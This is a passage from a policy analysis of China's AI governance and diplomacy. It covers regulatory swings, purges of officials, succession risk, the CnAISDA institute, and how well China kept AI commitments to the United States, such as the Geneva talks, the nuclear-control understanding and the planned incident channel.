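In January 2026 the labour ministry promised policy documents on AI and employment, and in October the State Council's general office issued guidelines. The guidelines contain 18 tasks in six areas, including support for people changing jobs and a system for assessing risks to employment, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reported that officials are to introduce AI first where workers are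 scarce or the work is dangerous, and to manage how fast it spreads in labour-intensive industries. The government gave months of notice and then followed through, which is a point in favour of predictability.

The guidelines fit Singer and Sheehan's cycle less well. In that cycle, a weak economy leads the government to loosen its control of AI, but here a weak job market is one reason officials want to control how AI spreads. Singer and Sheehan's warning has held up better than their theory, since policy after July 2025 neither returned to a crackdown nor moved steadily towards looser rules.

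### Why regulation swings

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, gives an explanation in DigiChina's collection that fits the Wuhan episode better. She describes "trigger-based regulation", a term from the Five-Year Plan. In her account, regulators let a new technology spread and often put off sweeping rules until problems become highly visible and politically sensitive, then intervene quickly.

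Zhang's 2024 book *High Wire* explains why Chinese agencies tend to go too far. They hesitate to act against a fast-growing industry until top leaders signal concern. The agencies then compete to show their zeal, and the leaders ease off only after the damage is obvious. So policy can swing even when the leaders' aims stay the same.

Zhang also sees a strength in the system, which can move fast when leaders want something. Robotaxis, for example, now operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States. But Zhang accepts that sharp policy swings can frighten investors, as they did during the crackdown. They create the same problem for a foreign partner, which could learn from this account to watch for public anger and scandals in China but would still have little idea when the next intervention would come or how large it would be.

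Kristy Loke, a researcher who contributed to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), argues that Beijing has promoted and governed AI at the same time since 2023, and that its support for openness goes back to its response to American sanctions in 2018. Loke sees Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai as the result of a long evolution, "not a sudden pivot", and rejects the common picture of Chinese regulators as reckless, anxious or rigid.

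Loke's argument that policy has been balanced starts in 2023. The crackdown, which was the largest swing in policy, had ended by then, so the argument can't show that it was only an adjustment. Goals like "development" and "security" are also broad enough to fit almost any policy.

There is better evidence for continuity in regulators' tools. The CAC created a register of algorithms during the crackdown, then kept and adapted it when policy loosened. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Regulators also first required labels on AI-generated content during the crackdown. They hardly enforced the requirement at first, but made it steadily more precise until detailed rules took effect in September 2025. Chinese AI companies will probably still have to register and label in five years, though it is much harder to predict how strictly regulators will treat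 them.

### Did the swings reach diplomacy?

If the domestic cycle drove diplomacy, China's foreign policy on AI should have changed at about the same times as its domestic policy. The 2020 crackdown came too early in China's AI diplomacy to test this.

The loosening after 2022 coincided with a diplomatic opening. Within about 18 months, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, attended the Bletchley summit and held official talks with the United States. But China kept engaging after DeepSeek restored leaders' confidence and some domestic controls returned. It held its first government dialogue on AI with Britain in May 2025, and later proposed and founded WAICO.

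China's language on AI safety changed at home before it changed abroad. According to Singer and Sheehan, China was already pursuing technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response by July 2025. A year later, in a speech in Shanghai, Xi asked the world for nearly the same three measures. Foreign diplomats who read China's domestic documents in 2025 could have predicted part of that speech.

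Binding practice has followed the diplomacy much less closely. China endorsed a warning about loss of control at Bletchley but didn't carry it over into its national standard on generative AI. An early technical document for the standard mentioned deception and self-replication by AI systems, but the drafters removed the reference and didn't restore it in the final version of April 2025. After the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society reported that people close to the regulators still understood "safety" mainly as security and control of information. In the same collection, Paul Triolo was more impressed by China's growing network of model-testing laboratories, but he found little public evidence that the strongest of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, could demand access to other companies' models before release.

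China has also moved faster on AI diplomacy than on AI legislation. On November 6, 2026, the legislature ratified the agreement founding WAICO, less than four months after China had signed it, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). It adopted several laws the same day, but none on AI. China can approve an AI agreement quickly when its leaders want one, but WAICO's founding agreement requires much less of Chinese companies than a national AI law probably would. An international agreement on testing frontier models would be more like a national law, because domestic regulators would have to keep enforcing it each time China tightened or loosened its AI policy.

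Domestic controls can also hinder cooperation even when diplomats' statements don't change. Singer and Sheehan mention that leading Chinese AI researchers were told to avoid travelling to the United States in case they gave away sensitive information. A technical dialogue on safety would need such researchers.

The sharpest conflict so far concerns possible limits on foreign access to Chinese models. Nine days before Xi praised openness in Shanghai, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed such limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Yet heads of Chinese AI laboratories told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to stop releasing their models. Graylin suggests that the laboratories might not have been told, officials might disagree, or the planned limits might be narrower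 than a general move to closed models. A foreign government that wants to build public services on Chinese open models would need to know which explanation is right, but could not have learned this from Xi's speech.

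## Dismissals, agency rivalry and succession in Beijing

Chinese officials may disagree about open models, as Graylin suggests, but foreigners now find it harder to know which officials matter. Since 2023 Xi has removed a foreign minister, a defence minister and most of the military high command. The party has also expelled or begun investigating a sixth of the two dozen senior leaders in its Politburo.

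### Two diplomats

Qin Gang became foreign minister in December 2022 and made his last public appearance on June 25, 2023. The ministry blamed his health when he missed a meeting in Jakarta. On July 25 the legislature replaced him with Wang Yi, his predecessor, and China has never publicly explained why. Reuters calls Qin a protégé of Xi (*Prominent Chinese diplomat Liu Jianchao taken for questioning, sources say*, Interaksyon, 2025).

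Qin's removal had little visible effect on policy, probably because his replacement, Wang, had run the ministry from 2013 to the end of 2022 and remained the party's most senior diplomat while Qin was minister. Within four months of Qin's removal, China had launched its Global AI Governance Initiative and signed the Bletchley Declaration. Wang was still foreign minister in 2026. The United States has had at least five secretaries of state since he first took the job, so China has been steadier at this level.

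The facts about Liu Jianchao took much longer to emerge. Liu ran the party's International Department, which manages ties with foreign political parties, and many diplomats in Beijing expected him to succeed Wang. Five people told Reuters that the authorities had taken him away for questioning in early August 2025, after a trip to Singapore, South Africa and Algeria. None of them knew why. Trivium China's *Frontrunner for foreign minister reportedly detained by authorities* (2025) noted that he had missed three events but cautioned that he might only be helping with someone else's case or that the first reports might be wrong.

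The party had replaced Liu as head of the department by the end of September 2025. It disclosed his expulsion only on October 29, 2026, according to Caixin's *62岁中联部原部长刘建超被开除党籍* (2026), 15 months after his last reported public appearance.

China's AI diplomacy continued without Liu. China had proposed WAICO four days before that appearance, and it founded the organisation a year later. But Liu's department doesn't negotiate on AI, so this is weak evidence that policy would survive the loss of someone who does.

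Foreign governments did lose a useful contact in Liu. Diplomats praised his ability to speak without notes, and he had met the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, in 2024. Such contacts matter most when an agreement is vague, because someone has to remember what both sides meant by it.

### The armed forces

Li Shangfu became defence minister in March 2023, disappeared from public view at the end of August and lost the job in October without explanation. In June 2024 the party expelled him and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe, for corruption. In May 2026 the courts sentenced both men to death, Wei for taking bribes and Li for taking and offering them, as Confirmado's *La Justicia de China condena a muerte a dos exministros de Defensa* (2026) reported.

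Li's removal may have made China easier to deal with. The United States had sanctioned him in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, and in 2023 China refused to let him meet the American defence secretary while the sanctions remained. His successor, Dong Jun, wasn't under sanctions and met the defence secretary in May 2024. Xi and Biden had by then agreed to resume military talks, so the change of minister was at most part of the reason they met. Dong was still receiving foreign defence chiefs in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's defense minister calls for joint efforts to safeguard peace, stability* (2026).

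Chinese defence ministers mostly handle relations with foreign militaries. The Central Military Commission commands the forces, and Xi has removed five of the six officers who joined him on it in 2022. The party expelled He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen, in October 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department.

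The party took another eight months to give details of the allegations. According to CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026), these were the first details that state media had shared. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) accuses the two generals of taking enormous bribes, forming "self-serving cliques" and being disloyal to the party. It doesn't mention any disagreement over policy.

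Zhang Shengmin is the only general left on the commission. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports that he also oversees internal discipline in the military.

Two months after the generals' expulsion, Xi and Trump reached the agreement on military AI that Bessent announced. The purge didn't stop Xi from making a promise about his own forces, but it could make the promise harder to carry out. Someone would have to decide which systems the agreement covers, rewrite procedures and train commanders, and a two-person commission has little capacity to supervise that work. Still, officers who have seen so many superiors purged may be quick to obey if Xi wants the agreement to work.

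### The purge in the party

When the Central Committee met in October 2026, 162 full members and 117 alternates attended, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) reports that the total of 279 was down from 315 a year earlier and the lowest in decades. The meeting endorsed 33 expulsions. Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore told Loo that the party had expelled about a fifth of the committee's full members, which he called unprecedented since China's economic reforms began.

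On November 24 the party announced an investigation of Chen Jining, its chief in Shanghai. He was the fourth member of the current Politburo to fall, after He Weidong, Zhang Youxia and the provincial leader Ma Xingrui, according to ABC News' *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026). Shanghai hosts the World AI Conference and WAICO. Chen once headed Tsinghua University, according to The Straits Times' *China investigates Politburo member Chen Jining, state media reports* (2026), and many of China's leading advisers on AI work there. But no public evidence links the investigation to AI.

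Even during this purge, China has kept more of its senior officials than the United States does under a new president, who usually replaces the whole cabinet at once. But foreign embassies can meet an incoming American team before the inauguration, whereas Liu Jianchao's foreign contacts had no time to prepare.

### Which agency handles AI

The agency with the most influence over AI has also changed several times under Xi.

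| Body | Main role in AI | Influence since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research and the 2017 plan | Led until about 2020, then fell behind |
| CAC | Rules on content, algorithms and chatbots | Led regulation from 2020 |
| National Development and Reform Commission (the planning commission) | Economic planning, including AI | Rose after ChatGPT's release |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industry policy and technical research bodies | Important throughout, but never clearly in the lead |
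| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Negotiations with other governments | Speaks for China abroad but has little authority at home |

In the first period, Singer and Sheehan write, the science ministry set up advisory committees and directed money to research, while the CAC had a marginal role. The CAC took the lead during the crackdown on technology companies. When seven agencies issued the rules on generative AI in July 2023, the CAC signed first, the planning commission second and the science ministry fourth. Chinese officials treat this order as a measure of influence, and such rankings affect budgets and careers.

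The planning commission gained influence because leaders wanted faster growth, and it pushed for reviews of how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence. Singer and Sheehan listed the leading agency for the period from early 2025 as "TBD".

The science ministry may have declined less than the signatures suggest. In 2023 the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, with the ministry serving as its office. The ministry lost several functions in the same reorganisation but gained a direct link to the party leaders who set science policy.

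A foreign partner needs to know which agency would carry out an agreement. Suppose China and Britain agreed to test powerful models for safety before release. The CAC's audits of AI companies have focused on politically sensitive questions, so if it ran the Chinese tests, it might concentrate on whether a chatbot gave forbidden answers about Taiwan. A research body under the industry ministry might also check whether the model would help someone make a chemical weapon. China's interpretation of the agreement could therefore change with the agency in charge.

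Some ideas have outlasted the influence of the agencies that first promoted them. In 2021 an advisory committee under the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, published a set of ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. The ministry lost influence, but the idea appeared in China's 2023 Initiative and later in Xi's speeches. Xue still chaired the national expert committee in July 2026. Long-serving advisers, as well as a long-serving leader, may therefore partly explain China's steadiness on human control, although advisers in China can't keep their influence without the leader's approval.

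### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Xue also helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its backers present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA's origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports.

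Besides Xue, they identify three main figures:

- Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua who has won the Turing Award, his field's highest honour
- Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a research centre at Tsinghua
- Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI

All of them had spoken publicly about AI risks before the association existed, and Yao has warned that AI could eliminate humanity.

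Several Chinese groups had competed to become the national institute. Rival organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute that didn't yet officially exist. CnAISDA avoided a choice between the groups by bringing together universities, laboratories and research bodies under the industry ministry. It debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

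The association's official standing is unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues find this credible, but they couldn't establish which agency provided the support and suggest the planning commission as one possibility. As of June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

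CnAISDA can offer a foreign safety institute a single point of contact and a hearing from people with access to China's leaders. The institute may also be able to arrange technical work with individual members. Singapore, for example, has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Some members already test whether models would help users produce dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

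CnAISDA can't commit the Chinese government to anything. It doesn't test models and has no visible power to make a company hand one over before release. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have signed safety commitments, but a separate industry alliance published them. American officials have a further problem because Washington has placed the Beijing Academy on a list that restricts exports to it.

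Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA may have influenced Xi. In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch, a Politburo study session called for the monitoring, warning and emergency systems Xi later promoted in Shanghai. The timing is consistent with that influence, but the party had already called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, so leaders may have reached the same view without the group.

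The American institute hasn't been a stable counterpart for partners either. Its founding director resigned shortly after Trump returned to office, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It kept many of its core functions and, unlike CnAISDA, can test models.

### Factions or competing loyalists

Before Xi consolidated power, many analysts explained Chinese politics as competition between factions. The political scientist Cheng Li described a party divided between a coalition led by the children of senior officials and another of people who had risen through the Communist Youth League. If factions like these still competed, foreigners could tell from a purge which side was losing, and they might expect policy to shift accordingly.

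Xinhua's charge of "self-serving cliques" slightly supports this view, since it implies that the two generals had their own followers. But a group that trades promotions for bribes need not have a different foreign policy.

The main evidence against factions is that so many of the dismissed officials had risen under Xi. Chen Gang points out that the expelled members of the Central Committee joined it at the 2022 congress, after surviving ten years of Xi's anti-corruption campaign. It is therefore more likely that networks of loyalists, many of them tied to Xi by past service in the same provinces or army units, compete for his favour and for senior posts. When one network loses, its members lose their jobs, but Xi still sets the policy. This fits the record in AI diplomacy, where no dismissal has led to a visible change of position. It is also possible that many of these officials were simply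 corrupt, as the party says.

Xi's dominance helps position continuity, because no rival group can easily overturn his policies. It is less reassuring about commitment reliability, because if Xi can remove his most senior general and a sixth of the Politburo, it is hard to see who in the elite could impose audience costs on him for breaking an AI agreement.

Xi's control is weaker at lower levels of government. Anthony Saich of Harvard told Loo that local officials frustrate Xi because they often "feign compliance or remain passive". Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich added that officials are punished both for making mistakes and for failing to act, so they concentrate on looking busy and report the numbers their superiors want.

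If the purges have made officials more afraid to admit failures, China could become less likely to keep an agreement to report AI accidents, even if Xi intended to honour it.

### How little outsiders can see

Xinhua announced the investigation of Chen Jining in two sentences (*Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation*, 2026). Bill Bishop, who has written a newsletter on Chinese politics for years, admitted in *Another Politburo member goes down* (2026) that "we have no idea what got him in trouble". Rumours in the preceding weeks had pointed to a different Politburo member, the party chief of Chongqing.

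Foreign reporting on these cases is sometimes wrong, and errors are hard to spot at the time. The *Wall Street Journal* was right about Liu Jianchao in August 2025, when Trivium's analysts were still unsure. In November 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Dong Jun, the defence minister, was under investigation, but he kept his job.

Forecasts about particular people have also been poor. Many diplomats expected Liu to become foreign minister, and some observers thought Chen might one day succeed Xi. People remember failed forecasts more than successful ones, so these examples probably make the record look worse than it is. Even so, a foreign government would be unwise to base an AI agreement on its relationship with one Chinese official below Xi.

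Secrecy also weakens the evidence that dismissals haven't affected policy. China's public positions on AI have survived the purges, but outsiders can't see whether instructions to negotiators changed, agencies quietly dropped plans or meetings never took place.

### Succession

Xi will be 74 at the next party congress, set for the second half of 2027, and he has no heir apparent, according to 14ymedio's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026). Analysts widely expect him to win a fourth term as party leader. That term would normally last until 2032, when he would be 79.

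According to American life tables, a man of 74 has roughly a one-in-five chance of dying within five years and a one-in-three chance within eight. Excellent medical care might lower a leader's risk, but he could also lose power or become too ill to govern. The worked example's assumption of a 30% chance of departure over eight years is therefore reasonable for an agreement signed in 2027.

The lack of an heir also makes the next leader's policies harder to predict. The party promoted Xi to its top decision-making body in 2007, five years before he took power, and made him vice-president in 2008. This gave foreign governments time to get to know him, and Biden, then the American vice-president, spent many hours with him in 2011 and 2012. Nobody in Beijing is in that position now. In America, by contrast, the vice-president takes over if the president dies, so other governments know in advance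 who the successor would be.

Chen Jining had been a possible successor to Xi. Leaders of Shanghai have often risen to the top of the party, and both Xi and his premier, Li Qiang, once ran the city. In *Xi Jinping’s Succession Conundrum*, Yang (2026) uses Chen's fall to argue that a dictator has to arrange his succession but can't tolerate an obvious heir, who would threaten his authority. Yang is an exiled dissident and a long-standing opponent of the party, but the argument would explain why a leader as powerful as Xi hasn't named a successor. If it is right, he is unlikely to name one until he has to.

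Specialists' forecasts for the next generation of leaders are cautious and focus more on its general outlook than on particular commitments abroad. *The Economist* expects younger officials to take more than 40% of Politburo seats, according to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet ZN.ua. Their education and experience differ from those of Xi's generation, but it doesn't assume that they will change China's course. The statistics on leadership change also suggest continuity, provided the successor keeps Xi's supporters.

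An informal promise Xi made personally to an American president would be at greater risk than China's general positions, especially if few officials knew the details or those who did had since lost their jobs.

The 2027 party congress should make the succession risk easier to judge. If the party promotes someone to the Politburo Standing Committee who is young enough to lead it after 2032, foreign governments will have a likely successor to study. Otherwise, any AI agreement that runs into the 2030s will depend on a leader nobody can yet identify.

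## What became of China's commitments on AI

Almost all of China's AI agreements with the United States are informal understandings between Xi and an American president, not treaties. Five are specific enough to track.

| What the two governments agreed | What outsiders can check | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| To hold government talks on AI (San Francisco, November 2023) | Whether the talks took place | One session in Geneva in May 2024, then none |
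| Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons (Lima, November 2024) | Almost nothing | No sign of a breach |
| To hold a government dialogue on AI (Beijing, May 2026) | Whether it met | It met in September 2026 |
| To set up a channel for AI incidents (Washington, September 2026) | Whether it exists, but probably not how the two sides use it | Still only a plan on November 10 |
| Humans should have a role in military decisions that use AI (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Almost nothing | American officials announced it, but China's readout doesn't mention it |

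### Geneva and the missing second round

Xi and Biden agreed in San Francisco that their governments would talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). China therefore kept its promise within about six months, but the promise was easy to keep because it required only talks.

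The United States and China never held a second round of the Geneva talks on AI. Biden and Xi were both in power for eight months after the first round, so a change of president can't explain the lack of a second round in that time. Fudan University dates the standstill to Trump's return to office in early 2025, which would fit the claim that stable leadership makes China the more consistent partner. Asia Society better explains the whole period by pointing out that both sides had sent generalists with no authority over advanced AI.

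It's also unclear how much credit China deserves for the months after January 2025. A meeting requires both governments, and the Fudan analysis doesn't mention any Chinese attempt to arrange one. The lapse is reasonable evidence that American policy changed, but a partner can learn little from it about whether China would have kept the talks going.

Diplomats and science officials shaped the Geneva round, but since the two governments returned to the subject in 2026, trade negotiators have coordinated the talks, according to Fudan University, which cites Reuters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads for the United States, and his usual counterpart is China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. Trade teams have the advantage of meeting often, and a vice-premier has the rank to instruct ministries, which China's foreign ministry lacks. But neither Bessent nor He regulates AI laboratories or commands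 troops, so the negotiators still aren't the people who would have to carry out a serious safety agreement.

### Nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Xi and Biden affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the best-known understanding on AI between the two countries, and both acknowledge it. Fudan University reports that many observers took it as a sign that the AI talks could extend to broader strategic questions.

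There has been no sign of a breach, but it is hard to imagine what one would look like. Neither government has an obvious reason to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war, and neither agreed to let the other inspect its command systems. The wording is also loose. If an AI system analyses radar data, reports that missiles are on the way and recommends a response, and the president has four minutes to decide, the president still makes the decision. The government has then arguably kept its word, even though nearly everything the president knew came from the AI.

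The understanding seems to have survived the American change of president. If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is right, Trump accepted a broader version in November 2026, covering major military operations, which would include the use of nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence against the idea that a new American president will scrap whatever the last one agreed, because the understanding didn't require the United States to change anything and Trump had little to gain by scrapping it.

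### Taiwan and the arms control talks

In July 2024, between the Geneva and Lima meetings, China suspended its arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi and Biden were both still in office, so the suspension shows that a dispute over another issue can stop a dialogue with China without a change of leader.

China can argue that it never promised to continue the talks regardless of what Washington did, and that arms sales to Taiwan, which it claims as its own, are a serious provocation. But the United States had been selling arms to Taiwan for decades, and China knew this when it agreed to talk. In the terms of the worked example, halting the talks is a reversal by a sitting leader and counts towards *w*.

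The suspension closed one channel on nuclear arms but did not prevent agreement on a closely related subject. Four months later, Xi and Biden reached an understanding in Lima on the statement on nuclear weapons. A partner could also have foreseen the risk of a suspension, though not its date, because Beijing has always treated Taiwan as the most sensitive issue in the relationship. The episode therefore counts more against the reliability of China's commitments than against its predictability.

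The 2026 agreements face the same risk. According to the official Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), Xi asked the United States to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks in relations, then a few sentences later called for closer coordination on AI. If Washington approves another large arms sale to Taiwan, China could suspend the AI dialogue as it suspended the arms control talks.

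This would matter most for the incident channel. During a crisis over Taiwan, each military would be watching for cyberattacks, and either might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack. A warning from the other side would be most valuable then, but China would also have the most reason to stop talking.

### The dialogue agreed in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Guo added only that the two countries needed to work together to develop AI and govern it better.

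Bessent had already described something more ambitious. During the visit he told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors" from getting powerful models. In an interview reported by Reuters, he also said that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Xi is unlikely to have agreed to help with that.

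China had therefore confirmed only that the two governments would talk. There is no evidence that it accepted the rest of Bessent's version, so its later conduct can't show whether it kept to it. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations found a similar gap in the wider results of the visit. Liu compared the two governments' readouts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) and concluded that they meant different things by "stability", which Liu calls a "mutually useful ambiguity".

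The promised AI talks took place. In July, the two governments planned to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026). They hadn't yet settled who would attend or what they would discuss (Quartz, 2026). On September 20, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries set up a system to alert each other to AI incidents. By September 24, they had held their first AI dialogue under Trump, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

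Both governments kept this promise about four months after making it, though President Trump nearly obscured the fact. On the morning of September 24, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards at the White House the same day, so Trump's description of China's position was at best incomplete. Foreign governments shouldn't rely on American officials' accounts of what China has agreed to.

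### The incident channel

Two days later both governments published the results of Xi's visit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's text on AI.

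| Point | Chinese list | American fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue |
| Status | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it | The two countries have "established" it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | In November 2026 | By November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "AI incidents" | Agreed, for "SI incidents" |
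| Terminology | Not mentioned | Both sides will say "super intelligence" rather than AI |

The texts on the dialogue and the channel are so similar that negotiators probably agreed on the wording. This makes them better evidence of a real commitment than Bessent's remarks in May or November. But the presidents had already agreed to the dialogue in Beijing, and their officials had just held a session, so China's list of eight results includes at least one that was four months old.

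The terminology is minor, but it is the easiest part of the American text to check. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. In the Shenzhen readout published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone two months later, Xi refers to "AI", and "super intelligence" appears only in the summary of Trump's remarks. Even on this point, the public texts don't show whether China broke a promise or never made one.

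Other results of the same summit were much more specific. The White House reported that China planned to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. China's list omits the coal but includes a promise to send two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. It will be easy to verify whether the pandas arrive, and trade figures will show how much coal China bought. By contrast, neither text defines an AI incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear what kind of incident would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

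China accepted the idea quickly. On September 21 it hadn't said whether it agreed to Bessent's proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), which adds that the Americans had kept chip export controls out of the talks. Five days later, the Chinese ministry's own list included the channel. At the end of the month, Jeffrey Prescott of the Carnegie Endowment still cited a report that China had been "noncommittal" and hadn't explicitly signed on (*Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, 2026). The ministry's list had already made that report out of date, at least on whether China accepted the channel in principle.

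Setting up the channel has been slower. On November 10, Bessent told a gala in New York that the two countries planned to establish it (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026), so nobody can have sent a warning through it before then. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Neither China's readout of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 nor AsiaOne's report of the interview Bessent gave the next day mentions the channel.

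Neither account mentions a November session of the dialogue either, although both governments had promised an "exchange" by the end of that month. The Korea Times, carrying a report by the South Korean agency Yonhap, said in September that this appeared to mean the coming meeting between Trump and Xi. If so, the two presidents kept the promise by spending part of an hour in Shenzhen on AI. If the governments meant a separate meeting of officials, there is no public sign that one took place. The promise is hard to check despite its deadline, because almost any conversation could count as an "exchange".

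The two governments can be clearer when they want to be, as they have been on trade. China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on November 13 and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The presidents had chartered the board in May, at the same summit that produced the AI dialogue. China's slowness on the incident channel therefore probably doesn't reflect a general reluctance to carry out Xi's agreements with Trump. But nothing public suggests that China has delayed the channel more than the United States has, and two months isn't long for rivals to set up a new arrangement.

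### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The most important of the five promises came from the Shenzhen meeting and concerned military AI, though it may not have been a promise. In one CNBC interview, Bessent described the agreement in several ways that don't mean the same thing.

He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be "launched" without a human being involved. The broadest reading would bar a drone from choosing a target by itself, but under the narrowest, a commander could approve an offensive in the morning and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets for the rest of the day. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Xi and Biden used in Lima.

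China's readout includes only Xi's general call for AI to stay under human control and does not mention military AI. The call appears among Xi's own remarks rather than in the paragraph on what both sides agreed, which mentions only an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

Two explanations are plausible. Xi may have accepted a specific limit on military AI and preferred not to publicise a restriction on his own forces. Or he may have repeated his usual formula, and the Americans may have taken it as agreement to something more specific. The two are hard to tell apart because Xi's formula, that AI should always be under human control, already covers military AI. A Chinese official could therefore confirm Bessent's account without accepting a new obligation.

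American officials' descriptions of these meetings have been unreliable before. According to Fudan University, Trump said on his way home from Beijing in May that chip controls "didn't come up", and then said that they did. Bessent is more careful than Trump, but he is a treasury secretary describing limits on two armed forces, and the Chinese readout names no generals among the officials who attended.

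The news aggregator BigGo Finance makes an even weaker claim in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase isn't in China's readout or in the Reuters account of Bessent's interview, so a partner shouldn't treat it as a Chinese commitment. According to the same article, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

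Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). They may do so when Trump and Xi next meet, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Until then, it is best to treat the understanding as an American account of what China promised.

Trump told Xi at the start of the meeting that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." This resembles the theory that a government places its trust in a foreign leader personally. Such trust is a weak basis for agreements that are meant to last, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and Xi's staying in office would not be enough to preserve the relationship.

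### Summits and UN resolutions

China's choices at international summits have been less steady than its speeches. It signed the declaration at Bletchley, did not join the governments' statement at Seoul in May 2024, and then signed the declaration at Paris.

China broke no promise by not signing the Seoul statement, though its absence looks like a reversal. The Bletchley Declaration didn't oblige governments to sign the next summit's text. China probably wasn't retreating from AI safety either, because its officials were discussing AI risks with the Americans in Geneva the same month. It seems more likely that China objected to that particular text, or to joining the other signatories, than that it changed its policy. Xi was in power throughout, so leadership turnover doesn't explain the absence.

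After signing the Bletchley Declaration, China didn't include the declaration's warning about loss of control in its national standard on generative AI. This didn't violate the declaration, which committed China to a shared concern and further cooperation but not to particular rules. But it suggests that partners shouldn't expect China's signature on a declaration to change what Chinese companies have to do.

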